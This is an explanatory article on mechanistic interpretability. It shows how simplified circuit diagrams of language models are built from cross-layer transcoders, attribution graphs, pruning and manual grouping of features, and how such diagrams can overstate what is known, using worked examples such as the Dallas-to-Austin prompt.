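# Simplified circuit diagrams of AI models and how they can overstate what is known

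## What a circuit schematic shows and what readers may infer from it

A circuit schematic is a small diagram of labelled boxes and arrows that researchers publish to explain how an AI language model arrived at a particular output. The boxes stand for things the model represents internally, such as a place or a word it is about to produce, and the arrows show how one influences another. Such diagrams come from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations. Those computations are produced by training rather than written by a programmer, and they take the form of billions of numbers that readers can't interpret directly, so they are hard to explain without some kind of picture. But a schematic with half a dozen boxes is drawn from a graph with hundreds or thousands of nodes, and that graph describes a stand-in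 for the model rather than the model itself. A reader who sees only the schematic can easily overestimate how much it shows about the model.

### Tokens, layers, features and circuits

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters, and outputs new tokens one at a time. Most current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. The model keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, at each token's position. Each layer reads this list and adds to its values, so the list at any depth is the sum of the token's original encoding and everything added so far. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into a score for each possible next token.

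A layer has two main parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions. Each of its units, called attention heads, computes how much weight one position should give to the others and copies information across accordingly. The MLP then processes each position separately, using many simple units called neurons. If a sentence mentions Dallas and the model must answer several words later, only attention can carry what the model computed at the word "Dallas" to the position where it produces the answer.

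Single neurons make poor units of explanation because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are units that are active on some recognisable kind of input or that promote some kind of output. One feature might be active when a text is about Texas, while another might raise the score of the word "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compare features to the cells of an organism but warn that features, unlike cells, are not well defined.

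A circuit is a part of a model's network of computations said to carry out a particular behaviour. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define it as a subgraph whose nodes are components or features and whose edges are the flow of information between them. They caution that an analysis can find a real causal pathway and still miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

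### From the model to the drawing

A schematic of the kind Lindsey and colleagues publish involves four objects: the model, a replacement model, an attribution graph and the schematic itself. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. Readers want to know about this model, but the boxes in the diagrams do not represent its neurons.

They refer to features in the replacement model, a more readable stand-in for the original. To build it, the researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder to reproduce the output of the model's MLPs using features in place of neurons, with a penalty that keeps the number of active features small. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. The replacement model is only a rough copy. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on method, measured how often a replacement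 model's most likely next token matches the original's. For a smaller, 18-layer model, the paper's largest replacement matched on 50% of a varied set of prompts, after the removal of prompts that the original got wrong or that were easy for it.

For any single prompt, the researchers can close this gap by adding error nodes, which represent whatever part of the original model's activity the features fail to reproduce, and by holding attention fixed at the pattern the original used on that prompt. The stand-in then gives exactly the original's output. But nobody can interpret an error node, and Ameisen and colleagues note that identical outputs do not guarantee identical mechanisms.

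The researchers compute an attribution graph from the patched stand-in. Its nodes are the features active on the prompt, the input tokens, the error nodes and the candidate output tokens. An edge between two features is a direct effect, equal to the source feature's activity multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target. Because the method holds attention and the other nonlinear steps fixed, the edges coming into a feature sum to the total input that determines its activity. Even a short prompt can yield millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph to the nodes and edges that contribute most to the output.

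The schematic is drawn last. People inspect the features that survive, label them, gather related ones into groups called supernodes, and draw an arrow wherever one group has a strong effect on another. The diagrams are "hand-drawn" in the sense that people chose the boxes, labels and arrows, though software may have rendered the lines. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes an automated procedure for grouping features by their behaviour, applied to prompts that include the Dallas example below. A diagram made that way would still be a simplification, but its boxes would follow from a rule that someone else could run again.

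Older circuit diagrams look much the same but rest on different evidence. In what Barez and colleagues call task-level circuit discovery, researchers look for a small set of the model's own components, such as attention heads, that is enough to reproduce a behaviour across a dataset. The usual example is the circuit for "indirect object identification" that Wang and colleagues described in 2023. In this task, the model should continue sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The boxes in a diagram of that circuit are parts of the original model, and the claim covers the whole task. In a query-level diagram, the kind Lindsey and colleagues draw, the boxes are groups of features in a stand-in for the model, and the evidence comes from one prompt.

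### The Dallas diagram

The introductory example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* is a prompt that stops just before the answer: "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Claude 3.5 Haiku gives "Austin" a 98% probability of coming next. The model could reach this answer in two steps, as a person probably would, going from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it could have memorised the ending from similar sentences in training. Lindsey and colleagues set out to see which of these happens.

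Between the words of the prompt and the output, their diagram has six boxes. "Dallas", "state" and "capital" contain features tied to those words and ideas in the prompt, and "Texas" contains features for various contexts to do with that state. The features in "say a capital" push the output towards the names of capital cities in general, and those in "say Austin" push it towards that one word. The authors describe these paths through the graph:

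- Dallas, with some contribution from state → Texas
- capital → say a capital
- Texas and say a capital together → the output "Austin", both directly and by way of say Austin
- Dallas → say Austin, a direct "shortcut" that does not pass through Texas

The paper concludes that genuine two-step reasoning takes place alongside shortcut reasoning. The diagram's caption describes a "multi-step" graph "going Dallas → Texas → Austin", with a note that the graph is simplified and a link to a more complete one. Much later, in a discussion of patterns common to many graphs, the paper notes that it focused on the two-step path although direct connections from Dallas to Austin also exist. Readers who rely on the caption will miss the shortcut described in the text.

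### Leaving out and overstating

The Dallas diagram leaves things out, but that is not a serious objection to it, because a drawing of an attribution graph that omitted nothing would be unreadable. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge the omissions, calling their figures "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications" that they use for clear communication. They add that even the detailed interactive graphs behind the figures simplify the underlying model.

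A figure overstates, as opposed to merely omitting detail, when it leads readers to a claim that the evidence does not support. This depends on the caption and on what readers expect at least as much as on the number of missing boxes. For example, the Dallas diagram could leave out the arrow for the shortcut without misleading readers if its caption mentioned that a direct route from Dallas also contributes. The entire pruned graph, with every edge shown, would omit far less but overstate far more if it were titled "How language models recall facts", because it describes only one model's response to one prompt.

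Readers of a clean schematic can easily infer, without justification, that the mechanism shown is complete, that it is the only one, that its boxes are separate units that act in the order drawn, and that it holds beyond the prompts studied.

Perhaps the most natural mistake is to assume that a diagram is complete, because it runs from prompt to answer with no visible gaps. Lindsey and colleagues say that even their successful case studies capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. On the Dallas prompt, they noticed a feature in a late layer that lowers the score of "Austin" in just those places where "Austin" is the likely next word. They suspect that features of this type regulate the model's confidence but are unsure of their exact role, and none of the diagram's six boxes represents this one. Diagrams also omit features that do obvious work, such as registering that a sum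 involves numbers. These make up a large share of the active features on any prompt, and the model needs them even though they explain nothing of interest.

A larger gap is that the method takes attention patterns as given, so an attribution graph can show that information moved from one word to another but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues encountered this limit when they traced how the 18-layer model completes an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group". In their graph, the word "National" had almost no influence on the output. They hypothesize that it acts mainly by changing where the model attends, which the graph's edges cannot represent. A weak or missing arrow in a schematic is therefore poor evidence that a word does not matter.

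The paper's own findings show that the mechanism in the diagram is not the only one at work in the Dallas example, and the paper reports that parallel mechanisms are "the rule, not the exception". When Claude 3.5 Haiku names the sport that Michael Jordan plays, one pathway depends on features for Jordan himself, and another starts from the word "sport" and promotes sports in general. The Dallas shortcut also appears in another model. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind, report a similar prompt on Gemma-2-2B, a small and relatively weak model. The graph had both an intermediate Texas step and paths that went straight from Dallas to Austin.

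Two accounts for general readers leave out the shortcut. Anthropic's own summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), describes the Dallas case as two steps in sequence and concludes that the model combines independent facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response". VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* also contrasts a chain of reasoning with the recall of memorised associations. The role of the intermediate step is well supported, because the model answered "Sacramento" when the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones. But this result does not rule out a shortcut that also contributes to the answer, so it does not justify the words "rather than". Although both accounts are in prose, they draw the conclusion that a diagram with a single line of arrows from Dallas to Texas to Austin would encourage.

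Readers may infer that the boxes are separate units acting in the order drawn. This is partly right, because edges in an attribution graph run from earlier layers to later ones and never backwards along the sentence. But according to a note on one of the paper's sample diagrams, boxes are placed for convenience, and their positions need not correspond to tokens or layers. A box such as "Texas" can group features from several layers, in which case the step it represents doesn't happen at a single point in the computation. The "say Austin" box also looks like a stage that everything must pass through, although the Texas features also raise the score of "Austin" directly.

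The boxes are also separate partly because of how the researchers grouped the features. One of the features in the "Texas" box is active on text about law and government in Texas. The legal side is irrelevant to the Dallas prompt, so it makes sense to group this feature with others that represent the state. On some other prompt the legal side might matter, and the same feature would belong in a different box. The label "Texas" in the diagram refers to a set of features that play a similar role on this prompt. It would take further evidence to show that the model has a single Texas unit which it uses whenever the state comes up.

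An attribution graph is specific to its prompt, because the error nodes and fixed attention patterns used to build it change with the wording. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call such graphs "execution traces". They can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but not, directly, how it adds any two numbers, and they can follow the steps from Dallas to Austin without showing how models store facts in general. Lindsey and colleagues limit their claims accordingly, describing their case studies as existence proofs that a mechanism operates in certain contexts.

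The same team repeated the analysis with Oakland in place of Dallas and obtained an analogous diagram, with California and Sacramento in the corresponding boxes. This is some evidence that the Dallas pattern holds for closely similar questions about American states. It is much weaker evidence for anything broader, because the researchers chose their case studies from their successes, a selection they call biased. They estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. How the model handles the other three quarters is largely unknown, and the mechanisms there may well be messier than any in the published figures.

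## Choosing a prompt, tracing it and pruning the graph

Most of the simplification in a schematic happens before anyone draws the diagram. Researchers choose a prompt that gives a readable result, replace part of the model with a substitute, hold attention fixed, leave out inactive features and then delete most of the remaining nodes. Each step has practical reasons, but the steps remove very different things, and the scores researchers compute for their graphs reflect only some of what is lost.

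### Choosing the prompt and the token

The published case studies come from the roughly one quarter of prompts on which tracing worked for Lindsey and colleagues. On the rest, people who knew the tool well studied the graph and did not reach a satisfying explanation of what the model had done, though the graph was not necessarily wrong.

Researchers also choose which example of a behaviour to trace. One case study traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku ends a rhyming couplet with the word "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active at the line break before the second line, which suggests that the model plans its rhyme in advance. The researchers found such planned-word features in only about half of the poems they investigated. The model may not always plan, or the replacement model may lack features for some of the planned words. The diagram of the "rabbit" couplet would look the same if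 the rate were 10% or 100%, so readers can learn the rate only from the text.

Some case studies also use prompts that helped shape the method. Ameisen and colleagues list a sample of the curated prompts they worked with during development, and it includes the acronym and Michael Jordan prompts they present in detail. This is a natural way to develop a tool, but success on those prompts is weak evidence of how it performs on new ones. For their measurements, the researchers drew a separate set of 260 short passages from a public text collection, kept small because graphs take a lot of computation. Anthropic estimated that understanding a circuit also takes a person a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words.

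Researchers must then choose which output to explain, because a graph traces back only from the model's next token. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) starts from the smallest set of candidate tokens that covers 95% of the model's next-token probability, up to a maximum of ten. On the Dallas prompt, tracing "Austin" alone would be enough. In a longer answer, researchers have to pick a word, and the graph leaves out any computation that affected only the other words.

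### The replacement model and its errors

In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the output of the MLP at that layer and at every later one. The reconstruction of any MLP's output is the sum of what all the features at or before that layer write to it. Training balances two quantities. One is the squared difference between the real MLP outputs and the reconstructions, added up over the layers. The other is a penalty on activity:

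penalty = λ × the sum over all features of tanh(c × ‖W‖ × a)

Here a is a feature's activity, ‖W‖ is the length of the single vector formed by joining all its output vectors end to end, and λ and c are constants the researchers set. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the penalty roughly counts the active features. Raising λ leaves fewer of them active and usually makes the copy less exact. Researchers therefore start trading accuracy for readability during training, before they prune a graph.

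The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which 88 are active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 235 features active per token and an error of 21.7%, so the diagrams of this larger and more interesting model are based on a less accurate copy.

The 50% match reported for the 18-layer model comes from a harsh test. The researchers ran the replacement model by itself, so each layer received input already distorted by earlier layers, and one bad error anywhere could change the answer. The test also left out easy prompts, where agreement would probably have been more common. The result shows that the features alone often can't reproduce the model's answer on prompts of moderate difficulty. It doesn't show that the method captures half of the computation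 or that half of the published diagrams are wrong.

Error nodes make up the difference on any single prompt, but they have outgoing edges and no incoming ones. A researcher tracing a path back from the output has to stop at an error node, because nothing in the graph accounts for its value. Often there are enough other paths to follow, but there were not in one of the failures that Ameisen and colleagues describe. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could see features related to refusal but could not trace them back to anything in the request. They think the transcoder did badly because such text is unlike most of what it usually handles. In their joint review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that error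 nodes are in many cases too prevalent for anyone to trace the important circuits.

A reader can't work out how much of the influence on the output comes from error by counting the error nodes in a published graph, and that share matters more than the count. For the graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, Lindsey and colleagues merged the error nodes from all layers into one per token, which makes the graphs easier to read.

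### Steps that cross-layer features merge

A replacement model with no error could still compute its answers differently from the original. The cross-layer design makes one such difference likely, because a feature that writes directly to many later layers can replace a sequence of the original model's steps.

Ameisen and colleagues show this with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which calls for "Denmark". They compared their cross-layer transcoder with per-layer transcoders, whose features each write to only one layer. The per-layer graph contained a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features, each strengthening the next. In the cross-layer graph, these all collapsed into features at layer 1. For a capital-city analogy of this kind, the average path from prompt to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer transcoders.

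Much of this merging is useful. If a model only amplifies the same "Copenhagen" signal at each layer, one box explains as much as seven. Merging also protects the trace, since one missing feature in a chain of seven would break it. But in the per-layer graph, some Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other across layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this interaction. If the interaction also happens in the original model, the cross-layer graph misrepresents the mechanism as well as shortening it. Ameisen and colleagues don't settle whether it happens there, because a per-layer transcoder is an approximation too.

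The training penalty may make such errors more likely. When a feature writes to four layers with equal strength, its joined output vector is only twice as long as for one layer, because lengths combine as the square root of a sum of squares. A second active feature would add its own penalty term. The penalty can therefore be lower when one early feature writes a later result directly than when a later feature computes it from an intermediate step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the effect in a toy model that computes a Boolean function by a known circuit. The transcoder matched the model's behaviour but turned a circuit of several steps into a sum of single-step ones. The paper also presents what it calls preliminary evidence from real language models, in which the two types of transcoder sometimes lead to sharply different accounts of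 the same behaviour. Nobody knows the true circuit in those cases, so they can't show which account is right.

Merging tends to remove intermediate boxes, which matters for diagrams such as the Dallas one, where the question is whether the model takes an intermediate step. An intermediate box is unlikely to be a product of merging, but a direct arrow from the prompt to the answer could well be one, so the arrow is weaker evidence that the original model takes a shortcut.

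### What fixed attention hides

An attribution graph takes the attention weights as given. The model computes each weight by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from an earlier one, and the graph omits this comparison.

The omission can remove the main step. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The attribution graph has strong edges from features for the first "Sally" to features that promote saying "Sally", and to the output itself. These edges may be accurate, but they show only that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. They don't explain why itchose "Sally" over "sad" or "visiting", which also appeared earlier. Research on much smaller models had already identified the missing mechanism, called induction, in which an attention head gives weight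 to "Sally" because the word before it, "Aunt", matches the current word. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that on this example their method could count as a step backwards from the older work.

In another example, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year World War II ended, offering 1776 as option A, 1945 as B and 1865 as C. The model answers "B". In the graph, the answer comes mainly from a feature active on the tokens following "(B)", plus a direct path from the letter "B". The graph doesn't show the most important step, which is how the model distinguished 1945 from the other years. The researchers later found three features that seemed to be active on correct answers to multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features were crucial. Their route to the answer ran through attention, so it remained a conjecture.

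Ameisen and colleagues report many cases in which this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless", and say they focused on case studies where attention was not central. The published diagrams therefore under-represent behaviour that depends heavily on attention, and a reader who saw all of them would get a skewed picture of how such models work.

Four months later, some of the same researchers went back to both prompts with a method for tracing attention. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the fact that an attention score has a simple form before the model converts it into a weight:

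score = qᵀ W k

Here q and k stand for the residual stream at the two positions, and W is a fixed matrix belonging to the head. If q and k are both sums of features, the score splits into a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. Researchers can then list the pairs that contributed most.

For "Aunt Sally", this gave two linked steps. Some heads at the first "Sally" attend to the title before the name and copy across the information that this is an aunt's name. Other heads, at the second "Aunt", attend to "Sally" because they respond both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, Kamath and colleagues reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only where they entered the attention scores of a chosen 3% to 10% of heads. The model then predicted generic names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally".

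For the multiple-choice question, the researchers found that the heads generally tend to give weight to correct answers, and do so more strongly when the context calls for choosing among options. This supports the earlier conjecture. But error nodes prevented the researchers from tracing how the model had marked 1945 as correct.

Including attention in the graph also introduces new limitations. To keep the number of attention paths manageable, Kamath and colleagues built these graphs from sparse autoencoders, which split the residual stream into features, instead of transcoders. The effects that pass through MLPs are then no longer linear, so those edges may be harder to interpret or may hold only very close to the prompt studied. Attention weights also depend on competition among positions, and the method cannot automatically identify why a head did not attend to the other positions.

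### Edge weights and inactive features

In symbols, the direct effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is:

edge weight from s to t = aₛ × w(s→t)

Here aₛ is the source's activity and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection, which adds up every direct route from one to the other, whether along the residual stream or through attention heads, but leaves out routes through other features. Because a cross-layer feature writes to several layers, the full expression is a sum over the layers ℓ from the source's own up to the one just before the target:

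w(s→t) = Σ dₗᵀ Jₗ e

In this sum, dₗ is the vector that the source writes at layer ℓ, e is the vector with which the target reads its input, and Jₗ is the fixed linear map from the source's output at layer ℓ to the target's input. A source with an activity of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to the target contributes 2 to the target's input. A source with an activity of zero contributes nothing, however strong its connections are.

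The graph omits inactive features because all their outgoing edges would be zero, and a replacement model has tens of millions of such features on any prompt. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* also computes effects only from active features, error nodes and input tokens.

Sometimes the model's answer depends on a feature being off. Lindsey and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that promote declining to answer and are active by default when someone asks a question. When the question concerns a familiar person such as Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppress these default features, and the model answers. The suppressed features have zero activity on that prompt, so the graph omits both them and their suppression. A schematic could show how the model arrives at "basketball" but not why it answered instead of declining.

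The researchers found this circuit by comparing prompts. The "can't answer" features were active on a prompt about "Michael Batkin", an invented name, so the researchers could identify them there and add them to the graph for Michael Jordan. This approach works when someone already suspects which features might have been active. Ameisen and colleagues have no general way to find the relevant few among tens of millions of inactive features, and they note that this weakens one advantage of attribution graphs, that researchers can explore them without a hypothesis.

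### From edges to influence

A direct edge is a poor measure of importance, because a feature may act on the output mainly through other features. Pruning therefore uses a measure that counts indirect effects. Ameisen and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. Replace every edge weight by its absolute value.
2. Divide the edges coming into each node by their total, so that they sum to 1. Call the resulting table of numbers the matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source.
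3. Add up the strengths of all paths of every length, where the strength of a path is the product of its edges.

Multiplying A by itself gives the combined strength of all two-step paths, a third factor of A gives the three-step paths, and so on. The matrix of total influence is therefore

B = A + A² + A³ + ... = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The sum comes to an end because edges in the graph only run forward, so no path can go round in a circle. To get a single influence score for a node, the researchers average its entries in the rows of B that belong to output tokens, weighted by the probability of each token.

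The first step discards the difference between promoting and suppressing. If a feature receives +5 from one source and −4 from another, its net input is only 1, but the two sources get shares of 5/9 and 4/9. This is sensible for deciding which nodes to keep, since a strong suppressor matters as much as a strong promoter. But it also means that an influence score doesn't show whether an arrow represents promotion or suppression.

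*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) gives compact definitions of two summary scores based on these quantities. The completeness score, which is local, is the average fraction of a node's incoming influence that comes from non-error nodes, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. The replacement score, which is global, is the fraction of influence on the output that travels from the input tokens without passing through any error node.

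The replacement score is usually lower than completeness because losses multiply along a path. If every node took 80% of its input from explained sources, a path of two steps would keep 64% of its influence and a path of four steps only 41%. This helps explain why, for one prompt reported by Ameisen and colleagues, the cross-layer and per-layer graphs had almost the same completeness, 0.80 and 0.78, but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. A transcoder can therefore raise the replacement score by shortening paths, even where it does so by merging steps that the original model takes separately.

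### The pruning rule on five nodes

The algorithm first prunes the nodes, keeping those with the highest influence scores until they account for a set share of the total, 80% by default. It then recalculates influence on the smaller graph and scores each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by the target's influence. It keeps the highest-scoring edges until they account for about 98% of the total. Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary and chose them by hand to preserve important paths while making the graph small enough to read.

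A graph with five nodes is enough to show what the rule can do. The nodes are the prompt, two features F1 and F2, an error node and the output, and the shares of input are as follows:

| Target | From prompt | From F1 | From F2 | From error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.5 | – | – | 0.5 |
| F2 | 1.0 | – | – | – |
| Output | – | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

F1 and F2 each affect the output only through a direct edge, so their influences on it are 0.6 and 0.3. The prompt acts through both features, so its influence is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.6. The error node acts directly and through F1, so its influence is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4.

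The replacement score is 0.60, the share that traces back to the prompt. The completeness score is the weighted average of the fraction of each node's input that comes from explained nodes. That fraction is 0.9 for the output, which has weight 1, 0.5 for F1, which has weight 0.6, and 1 for F2, which has weight 0.3. The score is therefore (1 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1) / (1 + 0.6 + 0.3), or about 0.79.

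If the node threshold is now set at 85%, the algorithm removes F2. The influence scores add up to 1.9. F1, the prompt and the error node account for 1.6 of this, or 84%, and adding F2 would exceed the threshold. F2's share of the output's input now counts as error, which raises the error share from 0.1 to 0.4. The replacement score falls to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and completeness falls to (0.6 + 0.3) / 1.6, or about 0.56.

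The pruned graph is easier to read because it shows a single chain from the prompt to F1 to the output, instead of two routes. But the route through F2 carried 0.3 of the influence from the prompt, as much as the route through F1. In this example, pruning kept F1, which is half unexplained, over the better explained F2 because F1's influence score also includes the influence that enters it from the error node.

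The size of the apparent loss also depends on how the scores are calculated. If someone deleted F2 and rescaled the output's other inputs to sum to 1, the replacement score would be 0.43 and completeness 0.69, although the model and the drawing would be the same under either method. Scores for a pruned graph are informative only if the deleted nodes count as errors, as they do in the scores that Ameisen and colleagues report.

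### Pruning real graphs

With the default settings, pruning reduces the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500, and lowers completeness by roughly 20%. Much of the reduction in edges comes from removing nodes. If connections were evenly spread, a tenth of the nodes would have a hundredth of the edges between them, so the separate step for pruning edges would account for the remaining factor of about five. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

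Ameisen and colleagues also pruned the graph for a single acronym prompt at four thresholds:

| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The first cut, from 236 nodes to 137, removes 99 nodes and lowers completeness by 0.04. Going from 55 to 27 removes only 28 nodes but lowers completeness by 0.12, about ten times as much per node. The loss per node therefore rises steeply just as the graph approaches a size that a person could take in at a glance. These figures are for one prompt, but a similar pattern is bound to appear whenever the algorithm removes the least influential nodes first.

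Graphs built with better transcoders start with higher scores. *Cross-Layer TopK* reports an average replacement score of 0.617 and completeness of 0.902 over 100 prompts for its best design. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes an open-source library for training transcoders, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on the small models GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These results can't be used to rank the transcoders, because the scores also depend on the prompts and the number of active features.

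A graph can get a perfect replacement score without being readable. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) notes that a graph built from all of the model's own MLP neurons scores 1.0, because nothing has to be reconstructed and so there are no errors. But such a graph has far too many active units, and many of them respond to unrelated things. The score measures how much of the influence passes through nodes that researchers can inspect, not whether anyone understands those nodes, and it takes the attention patterns as given. The "Aunt Sally" graph could therefore score very well.

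Some graphs are incomplete before pruning starts. On long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues can build the graph outwards from the output, expanding the most influential nodes first and stopping at a set number. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* traces at most the 7,500 most influential features, partly to save memory. Training a transcoder to have few active features also yields a smaller graph, which needs less pruning. In their joint review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues tested different combinations of sparsity and pruning. For a given final graph size, they got the best replacement scores by training transcoders with about five to ten times as many active features as they wanted to keep, then pruning the rest.

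The choice of ranking rule also matters, most for small graphs. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) compared several ways of ranking cross-layer features, keeping up to 800 of them. The main methods performed about equally well with 400 or more features but differed with 200 or fewer, the range the paper considers suitable for people to interpret. Ranking features by deleting each one and measuring the effect did badly when keeping many features, because most single deletions had no effect. On the small model Gemma-2-2B, an average of only about 185 features per graph had any measurable effect alone, so the method ordered the rest at random. Other features can apparently compensate for a deleted one, so a feature that seems unnecessary by itself may still be part of the mechanism.

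To check whether a result depends on the pruning settings, *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) prunes the same raw graph under several configurations and gives each edge a stability score, the fraction of configurations that retain it. The strict version of the resulting circuit contains only the edges that every configuration retains. This guards against edges that appear only because of an arbitrary threshold, but not against faults in the raw graph, because every configuration uses the same replacement model and the same fixed attention.

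Lindsey and colleagues did an extra round of pruning on the graphs that accompany the diagrams of Claude 3.5 Haiku, to make them easier to explore. No threshold determined the result of this step, because they first tagged some key nodes of interest so that the algorithm would keep them. A reader who checks a schematic against its interactive graph therefore sees a selection that the researchers' interpretation has already influenced.

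## Grouping nodes, naming them and drawing the arrows

A pruned graph still has dozens or hundreds of nodes, while a schematic has room for about ten boxes. Researchers do most of this reduction by judgement, deciding which nodes belong together, what to call each group, and which groups and arrows to leave out of the figure. They calculate the strength of an arrow between two groups with a formula, but the result depends on how they formed the groups.

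### Which nodes share a box

Grouping is easy for the acronym prompt. When the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters on this prompt, so those differences don't, as with the feature for Texas law in the Dallas diagram. All three features also have positive edges to the same later nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues draw them as a single box.

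The researchers have no fixed criterion for grouping nodes. Depending on the prompt, they group nodes that are active in similar contexts, have similar links to input or output tokens, or have similar edges in the graph. They choose the similarity that matters for "the claim we are making about the mechanism". They also generally want the nodes in a group to promote each other and to push later nodes in the same direction. They tried to automate the grouping by clustering features on their output vectors or on the graph's table of edges, but no automatic method covered all the groupings they needed to illustrate their claims.

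Grouping nodes to suit a claim is a reasonable way to explain a finding, but it makes the diagram weaker evidence for that finding. For example, someone who suspected that capital letters affect how the model builds acronyms would have reason to split the "Digital" box by case, which would add boxes to the drawing without changing the underlying graph.

Other boxes hold features with much less in common. In the 18-layer model's graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one box is labelled "Michael Jordan and other celebrities". It contains features sensitive to "Michael", an early feature that recognises the pair "Michael Jordan", features for other celebrities, and features that respond both to Michael Jordan and to unrelated things. The researchers included one feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on Michael Jordan. They describe what happens at the word "Jordan"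 as a complex set of mechanisms. The features for "Michael" and the one for the full name probably do different jobs, and a single box does not show any steps between them.

Researchers need to group features partly because a single feature is often narrower than the idea they want to discuss. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be, but they found only features that were active on some of the prompts. Features also seemed to become less general as the transcoder got larger. A smaller transcoder's features might therefore need less grouping, but they would also capture less of the model's computation.

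Because of this, a box labelled "say 'during'" could contain different features in the diagrams for different prompts. The "say a capital" features behind the Dallas and Oakland diagrams could also differ. Matching labels therefore don't establish that the model reuses a mechanism, and a reader who wants to know has to compare the lists of features. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that manual grouping makes it harder to study how far mechanisms generalise and probably loses information.

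Boxes also differ in how many features they contain. In the acronym diagram, the box for saying "D" as the first letter has six, while the one for saying "A" as the second letter has only one. The labels "say D_" and "say _A" don't show this difference.

### Choosing the labels

To label a feature, researchers read the excerpts of text on which it is most active and check which output tokens it promotes or suppresses. This is easiest for features in early layers that respond to a particular word and for features in late layers that promote one. Features in the middle layers are more abstract, so Ameisen and colleagues may also look at a feature's neighbours in the graph. These are useful evidence, but a label that relies on them isn't independent support for a path through that feature. If a researcher decides that an ambiguous feature means "Texas" partly because it lies between "Dallas"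 and "Austin", the path from Dallas through Texas to Austin will look coherent partly because of how the feature was labelled.

The team sometimes started from automatically generated labels but generally found human labels more reliable. They did not try to measure how coherent their groups were and left readers to judge this.

Addition gave them a rare chance to check labels properly. If both numbers lie between 0 and 99, there are only 10,000 possible problems, and a researcher can plot a feature's activity on every one. Within that set of problems, the plot describes the feature's responses completely. The researchers found that they had made numerous mistakes when they labelled the same features from text excerpts alone:

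- They took a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 for a feature that represents any sum ending in 5, because of what followed it in the excerpts.
- They struggled to tell apart features that represent rough magnitude at different scales.
- They also struggled to tell whether a feature responded to only a few inputs or merely seemed to, because those inputs were common in the dataset.

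The first mistake would remove a step from a diagram. A feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers. Writing f(x, y) for the input when the problem is x + y, it follows that

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

No feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. A feature is active when its input is high enough, so one that is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, whose sums are not 5. The model therefore needs an intermediate stage of features, which Ameisen and colleagues call lookup table features. Each of these covers a combination such as 6 and 9 and feeds the features for sums. Someone who labels a lookup feature as a sum feature merges the two stages and draws a step that the features cannot perform.

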